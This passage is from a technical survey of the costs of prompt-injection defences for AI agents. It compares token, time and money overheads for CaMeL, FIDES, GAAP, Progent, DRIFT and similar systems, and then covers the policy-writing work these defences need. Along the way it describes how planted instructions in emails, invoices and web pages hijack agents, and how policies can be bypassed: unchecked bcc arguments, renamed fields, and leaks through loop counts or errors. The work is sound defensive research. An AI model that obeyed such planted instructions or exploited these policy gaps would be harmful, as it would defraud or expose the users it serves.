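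These numbers are rough because Kolluri and colleagues estimated them from logged conversations rather than using the provider's token counts, and the logs may have left out the tool descriptions. About 360 tokens per turn leaves little room for those descriptions alongside the instructions, the request and earlier results. If each turn carried another 1,000 tokens of descriptions, the banking factors for input would fall from 7.6 to 3.2 for FIDES and from 22 to 7.4 for PRUDENTIA.

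An omission in the other direction affects reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The logs did not record how many tokens these steps used, so the team reports no output-token or monetary cost figures for o3-mini and o4-mini. With o4-mini, average input for a banking task rose from 792 tokens under Basic-IFC to 5,368 under FIDES and 31,893 under PRUDENTIA. GPT-5, the newest model in the study and the one with which PRUDENTIA needed the fewest approvals, does not appear in the cost tables.

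The team also did not record running times, and uses the number of turns as a substitute. Across four models and four groups of tasks, FIDES took 1.2 to 2.2 times as many turns as Basic-IFC, and PRUDENTIA took 1.9 to 3.0 times as many. The difference in waiting time could be larger, because a turn that calls the quarantined model involves waiting for two models.

Some tasks need few or no extra turns. Kolluri and colleagues also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The user wants only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never has to open the hidden text. PRUDENTIA took 0.9 to 1.1 times as many turns as an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that the security mechanisms add no overhead on these tasks, but turn counts don't measure token use, and the planner still had to read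 its long instructions. The planted instructions also often confused the undefended agent used for comparison.

### Plans with branches that never run

Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, did count the output of a recent reasoning model. Their system, GAAP, prevents an agent from disclosing private data that the user has not agreed to share. Because GAAP protects only confidentiality, a planted instruction can still change what the agent does, provided the change doesn't cause such a disclosure. GAAP is therefore not a substitute for CaMeL or FIDES.

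Like CaMeL, GAAP has a planner that writes a program and an interpreter that tracks where values came from, but its language has only tool calls and "if" statements. It can also return selected results to the planner, which then writes another program. The labels on those results carry over to every call in the new program.

The team ran GPT-5.6 Sol with a high reasoning setting on 157 tasks, 97 from AgentDojo and 60 from AgentDyn. In the AgentDyn benchmark, the agent more often has to react to unexpected results. The team compared GAAP with an ordinary tool-calling agent and with a version of GAAP that writes its plans in Python. Token counts and costs cover all 157 tasks.

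| Agent | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost | Mean seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 4.58 | 0.18 | $28.25 | 28 |
| GAAP | 5.87 | 1.72 | $80.78 | 188 |
| GAAP with Python plans | 3.82 | 3.59 | $126.86 | 382 |

GAAP used 1.3 times as many input tokens as the plain agent but 9.6 times as many output tokens. It cost 2.9 times as much and took 6.7 times as long. Model calls took up almost all of the time, so the extra output also made it slower.

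Stanley and colleagues attribute much of the additional output to planning for events that don't happen. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to email a file to Alice and, if the email goes through, complete a task described in the file. A plain agent sends the email, sees the result and writes the next call. GAAP's planner has to write instructions for both success and failure before the email goes out, and only one set runs. If the email goes through, the planner has to write another program for the task in the file. The output counts also include the model's reasoning about each branch.

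Python plans used fewer input tokens than the plain agent, but they were so wordy that they doubled GAAP's output tokens and running time.

With caching, the ratio of GAAP's cost to the plain agent's would probably be higher. The dollar amounts match the full price of every input token, with no discount for repeated text. Input makes up about four-fifths of the plain agent's bill but little more than a third of GAAP's. If caching halved the input cost of both, GAAP would cost 3.9 times as much as the plain agent.

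The plain agent used about 11,200 input tokens per AgentDojo task, several times as many as Basic-IFC. This gap is consistent with the Microsoft estimates being based on logs that left out tool descriptions, though differences between models and agents could explain part of it.

As with IsolateGPT, the times exclude the time a person would take to decide, because the team treated every disclosure in these benchmarks as approved. In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP made 3.8 requests to the user per task without stored permissions and 1.5 with them. One early task needed 57 requests without stored permissions and seven with them. A model had written 80 of the tasks as variations on the other 20, so the same permissions came up more often than they might for a user with more varied tasks.

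### Separate machines for the agent and the model

Hardware isolation has a much smaller overhead. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent, its language model and outside apps into separate confidential virtual machines on one device, which are simulated computers whose memory the device's operating system cannot read. This lets companies that don't trust each other or the operating system supply parts of one agent without exposing their code or model weights.

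The designers tested their system with a chatbot and a travel planner, each running on two small models, GPT2-Medium and Llama-3.2-1B. No commercial device yet supported the Arm security extension that the design needs, so they used a prototype of the extension on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer. They report the median time of nine queries for each combination of application and model.

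With GPT2-Medium, the chatbot took 93.5 seconds when the agent and model ran as two ordinary processes, and 98.3 seconds in AgenTEE. This 5.1% increase was the largest of the four combinations, and the smallest was about 4%. AgenTEE took 1% to 2.5% longer than ordinary virtual machines. The time it added over ordinary processes grew with the length of the run, from about 5 seconds to 23, which suggests that the protected machines ran slightly slower throughout rather than adding a fixed delay to each query.

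AgenTEE's overhead is low because it changes where the model runs without adding to the model's input or output. It needs no quarantined calls, planning turns or instructions about variables. For the same reason, it does not prevent prompt injection. If the agent passed the Harbour Plumbing email to its model, the input would include any planted command, just as in a plain agent.

However, the experiment measures only part of the overhead of separation. The ordinary setup already ran the agent and the model as separate processes, so the 5% covers only the move to stronger protection. Abdollahi and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they timed exchanges between the agent and the model without tool calls. Agents that pass large files between several protected apps might slow down more.

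IsolateGPT runs its apps in separate processes, but planning and memory lookups account for about 98% of the extra time in queries with several apps. The remaining work, which would include starting processes and passing messages, adds less than a second.

### Baselines and unfinished prototypes

Designers can break down costs in this way because they control the whole system. Someone who measured only total time would see that IsolateGPT takes twice as long with several apps, but not that its spokes spend most of that time planning with a list of functions they may never need. Stanley and colleagues could likewise compare two planning languages in the same system and see how much the choice affected output.

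Designers also choose what to compare their systems against. VanillaGPT took about 30 seconds to plan how to type a short string, and isolation added seven seconds, which would be a much larger share of a faster agent's time. Kolluri and colleagues leave the undefended agent out of their cost tables, and AgenTEE's baseline already separates its main components. Designers can have good reasons for each of these comparisons, but another reasonable choice would give a different overhead factor for the same system.

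The prototypes probably use more computation than a finished product would. Kolluri and colleagues were studying how to reduce approvals and did not try to reduce overhead. They suggest running planning calls alongside other tool calls, and training the model on the instructions so that the prompt can be shorter. Wu and colleagues propose that IsolateGPT's hub check frequently used apps first and that each spoke receive only the functions it is likely to need. Stanley and colleagues suggest a more concise planning language, or writing each instruction only when the program reaches it. The three papers do not include measurements of how much these changes would save.

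## Overheads found when other teams re-ran the systems

Researchers who propose a new defence usually run older ones on the same tasks for comparison, and many of these comparisons include CaMeL. Depending on the team, CaMeL used 0.6 to 10.6 times as many tokens as a plain agent and took 3.5 to 14 times as long. The results differ partly because of the models and tasks and partly because of how each team counted.

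### The figures 2.82 and 2.73

The most quoted figures come from CaMeL's designers. Narisetty and colleagues give them as 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another defence, cites roughly the same numbers from the CaMeL paper.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, print the identical pair as a finding of their own. They ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o to test two "firewalls", which are extra model calls placed between an agent and its tools. One of these, the Sanitizer, rewrites each tool result to remove planted instructions. Their table of tokens per task leads to different factors for CaMeL:

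| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | Ratio of means to plain agent | Ratio of medians to plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Input | 3,764 | 2,004 | – | – |
| CaMeL | Input | 13,463 | 3,643 | 3.58 | 1.82 |
| Sanitizer | Input | 2,036 | 1,030 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Plain | Output | 303 | 271 | – | – |
| CaMeL | Output | 1,843 | 585 | 6.08 | 2.16 |
| Sanitizer | Output | 1,675 | 723 | 5.53 | 2.67 |

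Bhagwatkar and colleagues say their factors are "for the median task". Their Sanitizer factors, 0.51 and 2.67, match the ratios of medians, but their CaMeL factors match neither column.

"The median task" can also refer to the median of the ratios for individual tasks. Suppose a plain agent uses 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens on three tasks, and an isolated agent uses 3,000, 4,000 and 40,000. The medians are 2,000 and 4,000, so the ratio of medians is 2. The ratios for individual tasks are 3, 2 and 10, with a median of 3. The ratio of means is 6.7. All three are correct summaries of the same runs. The table doesn't contain token counts for each task, so it can't be used to check whether a median of ratios would give 2.82 and 2.73.

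CaMeL's mean token counts are far above its medians, which shows that a minority of runs used far more tokens than the rest. Its mean input is 3.7 times its median, compared with 1.9 times for the plain agent, and its standard deviation of 21,276 input tokens exceeds the mean. The difference between the two systems is larger for output, where CaMeL's mean is more than three times its median and the plain agent's is only 12% above. Programs that fail and have to be rewritten would produce this pattern.

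The median describes a typical request, but the total bill depends on the mean. Ten thousand tasks like these would take about 135 million input tokens with CaMeL and 38 million without it. At the Claude Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, with no caching, the average task would cost 9.1 cents with CaMeL and 2.1 cents without it, or 4.3 times as much with CaMeL.

These counts also leave out tool documentation, because OpenAI's interface doesn't show how it converts tool descriptions into tokens. The omission probably makes CaMeL look worse, because long tool descriptions usually add more to a plain agent's input than to CaMeL's. With 3,000 tokens of descriptions, three calls by the plain agent and two attempts by the planner, the ratio of mean inputs would fall from 3.6 to 1.5.

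Another result in the same table suggests that the exclusion may not have worked evenly. AgentDojo's tool filter, which removes tools from the agent's list, has a mean input of 16,562 tokens. This is more than CaMeL's, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues say CaMeL uses the most tokens of any defence. Two other teams found that the same filter reduced token use by about a quarter to a third. The count may be high here because the filter's prompt lists the tools as ordinary text, which the token counter included.

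Bhagwatkar and colleagues also timed CaMeL on the banking and Slack tasks. It took an average of 32.8 seconds per task without an attack and 65.0 seconds with one, while their own defence, the Sanitizer, took about 27 seconds in both cases. They emphasise that the Sanitizer was 2.5 times as fast in total on the attacked tasks, but it was only 1.2 times as fast without an attack.

The comparison does not include an undefended agent, but a separate timing of the whole benchmark does. In that timing, the Sanitizer took 3.3 times as long as the undefended agent on tasks without attacks and 3.5 times as long on tasks with them. Multiplying these factors by CaMeL's slowdown relative to the Sanitizer suggests that CaMeL took about four times as long as an undefended agent without attacks and nine times as long with them. The estimate is rough because the two timings cover different tasks.

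### CaMeL and IPIGuard under attack

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured much larger overheads. Its defence reruns each of the agent's decisions with the commands in tool results weakened, and blocks any tool call that no longer appears. The paper compares this defence with CaMeL and IPIGuard, which builds a graph of the tool calls a task needs before reading any results. IPIGuard is less strict than CaMeL because the agent may still use any read-only tool.

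The tests used 882 attacked cases from AgentDojo. The attack was disguised as a message from the user and named the tool and arguments the attacker wanted.

| Model | Agent | Seconds | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 11.5 | 11,924 | 811 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 165.5 (14.4×) | 126,572 (10.6×) | 22,727 (28.0×) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | IPIGuard | 102.9 (9.0×) | 43,862 (3.7×) | 12,138 (15.0×) |
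| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 14.2 | 22,770 | 467 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 105.4 (7.4×) | 89,720 (3.9×) | 3,242 (6.9×) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IPIGuard | 51.5 (3.6×) | 74,029 (3.3×) | 1,480 (3.2×) |

He et al. measured latency for CaMeL and IPIGuard at 3.6 to 14.4 times the undefended agent's. Only CaMeL on Gemini exceeded ten times, although the paper describes both systems as having "one to two orders of magnitude higher latency", which would mean 10 to 100 times.

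With only the model changed, CaMeL used 3.9 times as many input tokens as the plain agent on Llama and 10.6 times as many on Gemini. Much of the difference comes from the plain agent, which used almost twice as many input tokens on Llama as on Gemini. CaMeL's own input differed by a factor of 1.4, but its output was seven times as long on Gemini as on Llama. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, CaMeL cost 15 times as much as the plain agent on Gemini and 4.2 times as much on Llama.

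### Cost per solved task

These averages include failed attempts, so they make an agent look cheap if it gives up quickly. Dividing by the success rate corrects for this:

cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / share of tasks solved

The success rate has to come from the same runs as the cost. He and colleagues report success under the same attack, which gives the following results:

| Model | Agent | Calculation | Input tokens per solved task | Factor |
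|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 11,924 / 0.3322 | 35,894 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 126,572 / 0.4218 | 300,076 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | IPIGuard | 43,862 / 0.5964 | 73,545 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 22,770 / 0.4751 | 47,927 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 89,720 / 0.3968 | 226,109 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | IPIGuard | 74,029 / 0.5068 | 146,071 | 3.0 |

On Gemini, CaMeL's factor falls from 10.6 to 8.4 because CaMeL solved more of the attacked tasks than the plain agent. On Llama it solved fewer, so the factor rises from 3.9 to 4.7. The same calculation for time gives factors of 11.4 on Gemini and 8.9 on Llama.

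In runs without an attack, the plain agent on Gemini solved 57.6% of tasks and CaMeL solved 38.0%. Combining these success rates with token counts from runs under attack would give a misleading factor of 16.

The calculation still favors the plain agent because He et al. count a user's task as solved even if the agent also carried out the attacker's instructions, which happened in about a third of the plain agent's runs on Gemini. CaMeL stopped every attack, while IPIGuard, which had lower overhead, let through 4.9% on Gemini and 1.8% on Llama.

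Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time. IPIGuard's fixed graph of tool calls made these interruptions less common, which helped IPIGuard solve more tasks than the undefended agent.

### Fewer tokens but more waiting

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, a survey published in November 2025, found that CaMeL used fewer tokens than a plain agent but took longer. The survey tested several defences with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks. CaMeL averaged 5,083 tokens per task, 0.63 times the plain agent's 8,020, and took 17.3 seconds per task, 3.5 times the plain agent's 5.0.

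The survey attributes these designs' low token use to fewer turns and smaller contexts, which fits the earlier formulas for an agent that plans only once. The longer running time is also plausible, because writing a program takes more output than requesting a tool.

CaMeL solved 59.8% of the tasks and the plain agent solved 80.4%. Per solved task, CaMeL used 0.85 times as many tokens as the plain agent and took 4.7 times as long. The slowdown varied widely by type of task. In travel planning, CaMeL took 41.8 seconds per attempt and solved a quarter of the tasks, while the plain agent took 8.1 seconds and solved 70%, so CaMeL took 14.5 times as long per solved task.

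In the survey, IsolateGPT used 0.54 times as many tokens as the plain agent and took 2.7 times as long, but solved only 37.1% of the tasks. Per solved task, it used 1.2 times the tokens and took 5.8 times as long. Its designers had tested it on simpler tasks with an older model, and found overhead but no loss of accuracy on queries that used apps.

The survey tested each defence with every part that requires manual configuration disabled, which for CaMeL would include its security policies. The results therefore reflect CaMeL's planning and reading more than the complete system, in which a blocked call can end a run early or force a retry.

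### Progent and DRIFT

Estimates for Progent differ mainly because some teams write its rules by hand and others let a model write them. The survey found that Progent with handwritten rules prepared in advance used 3% more tokens than the plain agent and finished in 79% of the time. When a model wrote the rules, Progent used 14% more tokens and took 3.3 times as long. With handwritten rules, Progent solved slightly fewer tasks, 72.2% compared with 77.3%.

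Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, also found that Progent took 79% as long as the plain agent. They used GPT-4o-mini on tasks where the next action depends on what the agent finds, such as following instructions in a file. Progent solved fewer than 30% of these tasks. They conclude that it was fast because it refused before doing much of the work.

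*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Progent with DRIFT on the same model. DRIFT makes a plan and a table of permissions in advance, then uses a model to check each tool call and remove suspicious sentences from each result. The paper's own system, Tool-Guard, protects against commands that attackers hide in tool descriptions instead of tool results.

Without an attack, the plain agent used 0.84 million tokens to complete all of AgentDojo's tasks. Progent used 3.07 million (3.7 times as many) and DRIFT used 3.45 million (4.1 times as many). Progent took only about 1.2 times as long as the plain agent, while DRIFT took 7.3 times as long. In the travel tasks, the plain agent needed 11.7 seconds, Progent 11.9 and DRIFT 81.5.

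Progent's results in this test are almost the opposite of the survey's results with model-written rules, where tokens rose slightly and time more than tripled. The two teams may have set up the rule-writing step differently, since long prompts with short answers would add many tokens but little time. A developer can't treat either team's figures as typical of Progent.

### Re-runs with newer models

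Most of these measurements used models from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, *ActGuard* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDyn, the benchmark with less predictable tasks. CaMeL took 212 seconds per task, compared with 53.5 for the plain agent, and DRIFT took 4.4 times as long as the plain agent. With output tokens weighted at four times the price of input tokens, CaMeL's token cost was twice the plain agent's, and DRIFT's was 1.3 times the plain agent's.

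CaMeL solved none of the attacked tasks in this test, so its overhead per solved task is undefined. A developer who saw only the factor of two would underestimate its overhead. DRIFT solved 19.1% and the plain agent 35.4%, so DRIFT's overhead factor rises from 1.3 to 2.4 when measured per solved task.

*ToolFence* (2026) reports a much larger slowdown for CaMeL on 200 AgentDojo cases with Alibaba's Qwen3-max. CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, nearly 13 times as long as the undefended agent's 6.3 seconds. The paper attributes the difference to repeated rounds of writing code.

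*CapLite* (2026), which proposes a defence for small models, tested 15 such models. The undefended agent averaged 28,000 tokens per run. CaMeL averaged 93,700 (3.3 times as many), Progent 63,400 (2.3 times), IPIGuard 60,500 (2.2 times) and DRIFT 28,100 (1.0 times). Dividing tokens per run by the success rate under attack gives about 345,000 tokens per solved task for CaMeL, 169,000 for IPIGuard, 156,000 for Progent, 81,000 for DRIFT and 59,000 for *CapLite*'s own defence.

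DRIFT had low overhead in this test, but it stopped every attack on only four of the models, and on those four it completed less than 10% of the attacked tasks. CaMeL let through 20 attacks in 13,935 runs across all the models.

The following table collects CaMeL's factors relative to each team's plain agent.

| Source | Model | Tasks | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation* | GPT-4o | AgentDojo, no attack | 0.63 | 3.5 |
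| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 3.6 input, 6.1 output | about 4 to 9, estimated |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo, attacked | 3.9 input, 6.9 output | 7.4 |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | AgentDojo, attacked | 10.6 input, 28.0 output | 14.4 |
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max | AgentDojo, 200 cases | – | 12.9 |
| *ActGuard* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AgentDyn | 2.0, weighted by price | 4.0 |
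| *CapLite* | 15 small models | Attacked tasks | 3.3 | – |

CaMeL took at least 3.5 times as long in every test, but it can use either more or fewer tokens.

None of these tests used a leading model of 2026 such as Claude Opus 5.5. *SPIDES* (2026), which presents an information-flow design for browser agents, did include that model in tests of its own design. It estimates that a task cost $0.37 to $1.42 with the design and $0.17 to $0.66 without it, depending on the model. Both ends of the range are about 2.2 times as high with isolation. The estimates price every input token at the full rate because the logs didn't record which tokens came from a cache.

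Overheads can also change greatly when an agent controls a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports tests on 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in desktop applications. The undefended agent used 1.8 million input tokens and 13,120 output tokens. An adapted version of CaMeL used 3.0 million input tokens (1.6 times as many) and 456,105 output tokens (35 times as many). FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens (29 times as many as the undefended agent) and 1.9 million output tokens (143 times as many).

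The isolated agents had up to five attempts at each task. If the undefended agent had only one, CaMeL's token overhead factors per attempt would be as low as 0.33 for input and 7 for output. CaMeL cost $5.40 to run and FIDES cost $76.07. Adding checks for tampering with what the agent sees raised CaMeL's cost to $11.57 or $18.37, depending on the check. The undefended agent ran on a local model that the researchers counted as free, so there is no baseline for calculating an overhead factor in dollars.

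### Why the factors differ

An attack can raise the baseline's token use as well as the defended agent's, because an undefended agent that obeys a planted command makes extra tool calls. In tests by Shi, Wang et al., the attack almost doubled the plain agent's total, from 0.84 to 1.61 million tokens. DRIFT's total rose proportionally less, so its overhead factor fell from 4.1 to 3.0. He et al. noticed the same effect on Gemini, so CaMeL's factor of 10.6 might have been higher with a baseline that ignored the attack.

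Attacks can also slow CaMeL itself, whose running time doubled under attack in the firewall tests. Attacks in a benchmark could therefore either raise or lower the measured overhead factor. Measurements on clean tasks are more relevant to a developer whose agent rarely meets an attack.

Results for CaMeL also vary with its setup, because its planner writes code for tool results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a description of each tool's output format to solve a reasonable share of tasks. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions by default, and a plain agent can manage without them because it sees the output before deciding what to do next. Without them, more of CaMeL's programs will probably fail, so they could save several attempts even though they lengthen the prompt.

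Some teams run CaMeL without its policies. *MetaPI* (2026), for example, used the default setting, which allows every tool call, although a policy for the benchmark's apps was available. With this setting, CaMeL relies for protection entirely on planning before it reads untrusted text. Such a test does not measure how CaMeL performs when a policy checks every payment.

The model affects the success rate as well as the number of tokens. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran CaMeL and DRIFT on five models, and the two systems' success rates on clean AgentDojo tasks included 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. At the same cost per attempt, the lower rate would make each solved task 2.5 times as expensive.

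Most of the teams that re-ran CaMeL were promoting a defence of their own, so they had more reason to tune their own system carefully than to fix CaMeL's failed programs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's published results, so they compared their success rates with those its designers had reported.

A team's choice of what to count can also favour its own defence. Both *ToolFence* and the paper by He and colleagues count only the tokens used by the model carrying out the user's task, leaving out those used by separate models that help to check tool calls. Each paper's own defence uses such models. The time measurements include calls to these models, so they make a fairer comparison. On Gemini, AttriGuard's token count was only 7% higher than the plain agent's for input, but it took 2.8 times as long.

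The survey reported the lowest overhead factors for CaMeL, and its authors had no competing defence in the comparison. This is consistent with bias among the other teams but doesn't establish it, because the survey also avoided attacks and switched off the parts that need manual setup. *ActGuard* does promote a rival defence, but its time factor for CaMeL is 4.0, close to the survey's 3.5. To separate the effect of authorship from these other differences, two teams would need to run the same version of CaMeL on the same model and tasks, and publish the tokens and time for each run.

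## The code, labels and policies that developers must write and maintain

In those comparisons, someone had already built the isolated agent, labelled its data and written its policies before each run. No published study appears to have counted the hours of work or lines of policy this takes, measured how often policy writers make mistakes, or observed them at work. The evidence consists of released software, its documentation and a few experiments in which a language model wrote the policies.

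### What a team has to build

CaMeL requires the most new code, because its interpreter has to run a restricted form of Python and record the origin of every value. When a program joins two pieces of text, the interpreter simply gives the result the origins of both. Origins are harder to track through loops and errors. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times. The number never appears in a request, but the owner of the page can learn it by counting the visits. A program that fails only when a secret meets some condition also reveals one bit each time it runs. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one through errors that an attacker can trigger.

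Tallam and Miller suggest that the interpreter cap any loop whose length depends on confidential data, and return errors as ordinary values that the program must handle. They would eventually replace Python with a small language that has bounded loops and no exceptions, so that software could check a whole program before it runs. Each restriction makes the interpreter easier to verify but gives the planner fewer ways to write a working program.

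FIDES needs no program interpreter, and developers no longer have to write its label tracking because Microsoft includes FIDES as an experimental Python feature in Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows how to add FIDES to an agent that sorts bug reports and requests on GitHub. One configuration object switches on label tracking, policy checks and a quarantined model. The developer still has to label the data sources and set rules for the tools. In its safety guidance, Microsoft makes developers responsible for validating inputs, securing data flows and configuring tools.

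Microsoft writes in its documentation that a label on returned data is the only security code most tools need. In the GitHub example, a few lines inside the `read_issue` tool mark each issue as untrusted, because outsiders can write issues, and as public or private depending on the repository. One label covers the title, the text and the author's name. Labelling each field separately, which Costa and colleagues also allow, takes more work. Narisetty and colleagues think every system they surveyed under-specifies how to assign these initial labels, and they expect real deployments to fail at this step. For example, a developer might mark an email sender's address as trusted, but senders can forge addresses unless the mail system checks them.

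Developers must also declare formats for tool outputs. CaMeL's planner writes code for results it hasn't seen, and FIDES uses data types to limit how much an attacker can convey through a quarantined model's answer. FIDES ranks answers by how much they can convey, with yes-or-no answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. The developer must decide which of these types a policy will let an agent act on. A choice among eight saved payees carries only three bits, but that is enough for an attacker with a forged invoice to choose which of the eight gets the money.

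GAAP, the system that protects private data, needs no trust labels, but someone has to annotate each tool with the parties that will see each argument. Saving a file to OneDrive reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it reveals it to the email provider and the recipient. The annotations also cover the kinds of data a tool can return. An airline's service, for example, might return a passport number but never a password. Stanley and colleagues hope that contributors will build a shared, open-source library of annotations that anyone can audit. A company would still have to annotate its own internal tools.

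### One email policy in three styles

Suppose an assistant has a tool called `send_email(to, body)`. The company wants emails to go only to people the user chose, and to contain only what those people may see. A policy in CaMeL's style is a function that looks at where each argument came from:

```
function check_send_email(to, body):
    if "to" comes from anywhere except
       the user's request or the address book:
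        ask the user
    if "body" comes from a private file
       and "to" is outside the company:
        ask the user
    otherwise allow
```

This function wrongly blocks a reply to a new supplier, because the agent can find the address only in the supplier's own email. It can also let through a forged account number when the user asks the agent to send Ben in accounts a summary of the week's invoices. Both checks pass because Ben is in the address book and an email is not a private file, so Ben may pay the forger.

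A FIDES policy compares labels. Kolluri and colleagues use the following combination for tools that send data out:

```
allow send_email(to, body) if
    the decision to send and the choice of "to" are trusted
    or everyone in "to" may read "body"
otherwise ask the user
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of a leak that this rule prevents. Alex's inbox contains sales figures from Priya and an email from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, their joined label lets only Alex read anything the agent writes. The agent can't send Marco the figures without asking, but it also can't send him "Thursday suits me", because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes.

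The same rule can let a harmful email through. Suppose the agent opens a public web page with a planted instruction to tell Ben that a supplier has changed banks. Everyone, including Ben, may read a public page, so the second condition holds even though an attacker chose both the message and the recipient. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection. It only prevents an attack from sending people information they aren't allowed to have.

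Progent's rules check the tool's name and the values of its arguments:

```
allow send_email if
    "to" ends with "@ourfirm.example"
    or "to" is "office@harbourplumbing.example"
block every other call to send_email
```

This rule blocks an email to a new customer even if the user typed the address, because it doesn't check where the address came from. It also allows leaks to approved recipients. Harbour Plumbing could hide a request for its competitors' quotes in an invoice, and if the agent followed it, the email would go to a permitted address. The label rule would block this email, since the invoice makes the context untrusted and Harbour Plumbing isn't allowed to read the other quotes. In CaMeL, the request would never reach the planner.

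Real policies are longer than these. Microsoft has published a sample policy for a tool that posts to a Teams channel, written in Rego, a language for access rules. It applies roughly the same rule as the FIDES example but takes twelve definitions. Four are general-purpose helpers. Most of the others fetch the channel's members through a second tool, compare them with the people allowed to read the message, and prepare a question to the user that lists any members who aren't allowed to read it.

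Even this short sample has a gap. In Microsoft's label format, confidentiality is either a list of readers or the word "public", but the policy is written for a list. Unless another part of the system converts "public" into a list, the policy finds no authorised readers for public text and may hold up a harmless message.

### When a tool is added or changed

The Teams sample is part of an open-source gateway that adds labels and policies to existing MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. To connect a new server, a developer has three jobs for each tool:

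1. Declare the format of the tool's results.
2. Write a Python function that works out the labels of the results from the labels of the arguments.
3. Write a Rego policy, or choose one that comes with the gateway.

A server with 40 tools therefore needs 120 pieces of configuration, although many would be short or identical. Microsoft also suggests a shortcut based on hints that MCP tools can already carry, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it reaches beyond a closed set of data, and whether it can destroy anything. An agent could always run a read-only tool that works on closed data, pass only public arguments to a read-only tool that reaches beyond such data, and ask the user about destructive tools. These examples don't cover a tool that sends email, which adds something without destroying anything. The shortcut also relies on whoever wrote the tool to classify it, so an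 error in a hint becomes an error in the policy.

Developers may find it harder to notice changes to tools they have already configured.

| Change | Work required | What can happen if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that reads data | Output format and label | Planned programs fail, or a default decides whether the data is trusted |
| New tool that acts | Policy, including which arguments must be trusted | The tool is blocked or unguarded, depending on the default |
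| New field in a result | Output format and possibly a separate label | The field inherits a label that doesn't suit it |
| New argument | New condition in the policy | The old policy ignores the argument |
| A file search starts to include documents shared by outsiders | New label | The agent treats outsiders' text as trusted |

Suppose `send_email` gains a `bcc` argument for blind copies. None of the three example policies mentions it, so each could approve an email that secretly copies a stranger.

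A policy can also break when a different tool changes. The Teams sample reads each member's identity from a field called `userId`. If a new version of the member-listing tool renamed that field, then under Rego's standard rules the policy would get an empty list of members, find nobody who lacked permission, and approve the message. A developer who updated the member-listing tool would have little reason to check the policy for posting messages.

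### Two general rules or a policy for every tool

Tallam and Miller predict "policy sprawl" in companies whose agents use hundreds of programming interfaces. Because CaMeL has a separate Python function for each tool, they expect inconsistent logic, duplicated rules and no central way to audit them. They compare this to settings drifting apart in large computing systems but provide no counts from a deployed agent.

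Kolluri and colleagues, by contrast, write that two rules "suffice to secure tool calls in most practical scenarios". The first allows an action if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, and the second allows data to leave if every recipient is permitted to read it. Tools whose actions have no harmful consequences need neither rule. They cite AgentDojo and WASP, the benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, as evidence. The Teams sample also gives some support, because it combines the same two rules for a widely used product.

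Developers must specify how both rules apply to each tool. For the first rule, they must decide whether the tool is consequential and which of its arguments must be trusted. For the WASP tests, Kolluri and colleagues sorted twelve browser actions by hand. They applied the rule to seven, including clicking, typing and opening an address, and exempted five, including hovering, scrolling and closing a tab. They considered the exemptions safe for sites like Reddit and GitLab, assuming that attackers can't change what those actions do. On another site, hovering over an item might run a script, so a developer would have to sort the actions again.

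The second rule requires a way to find out who will receive the data. An email address is enough for a message to one person. A mailing list requires a current record of its members, just as the Teams policy requires a list of the channel's members. Both rules also depend on labels. In WASP, the team labeled posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. This labeling requires knowing which parts of each page users can write.

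The two claims are therefore compatible. A company with 300 tools might need only two rules, but it would still have to decide whether each tool is consequential, choose which arguments must be trusted, and label every data source. This would take 50 hours assuming ten minutes per tool, or 600 hours assuming two hours per tool, including a security review. There are no measurements to show which estimate is closer.

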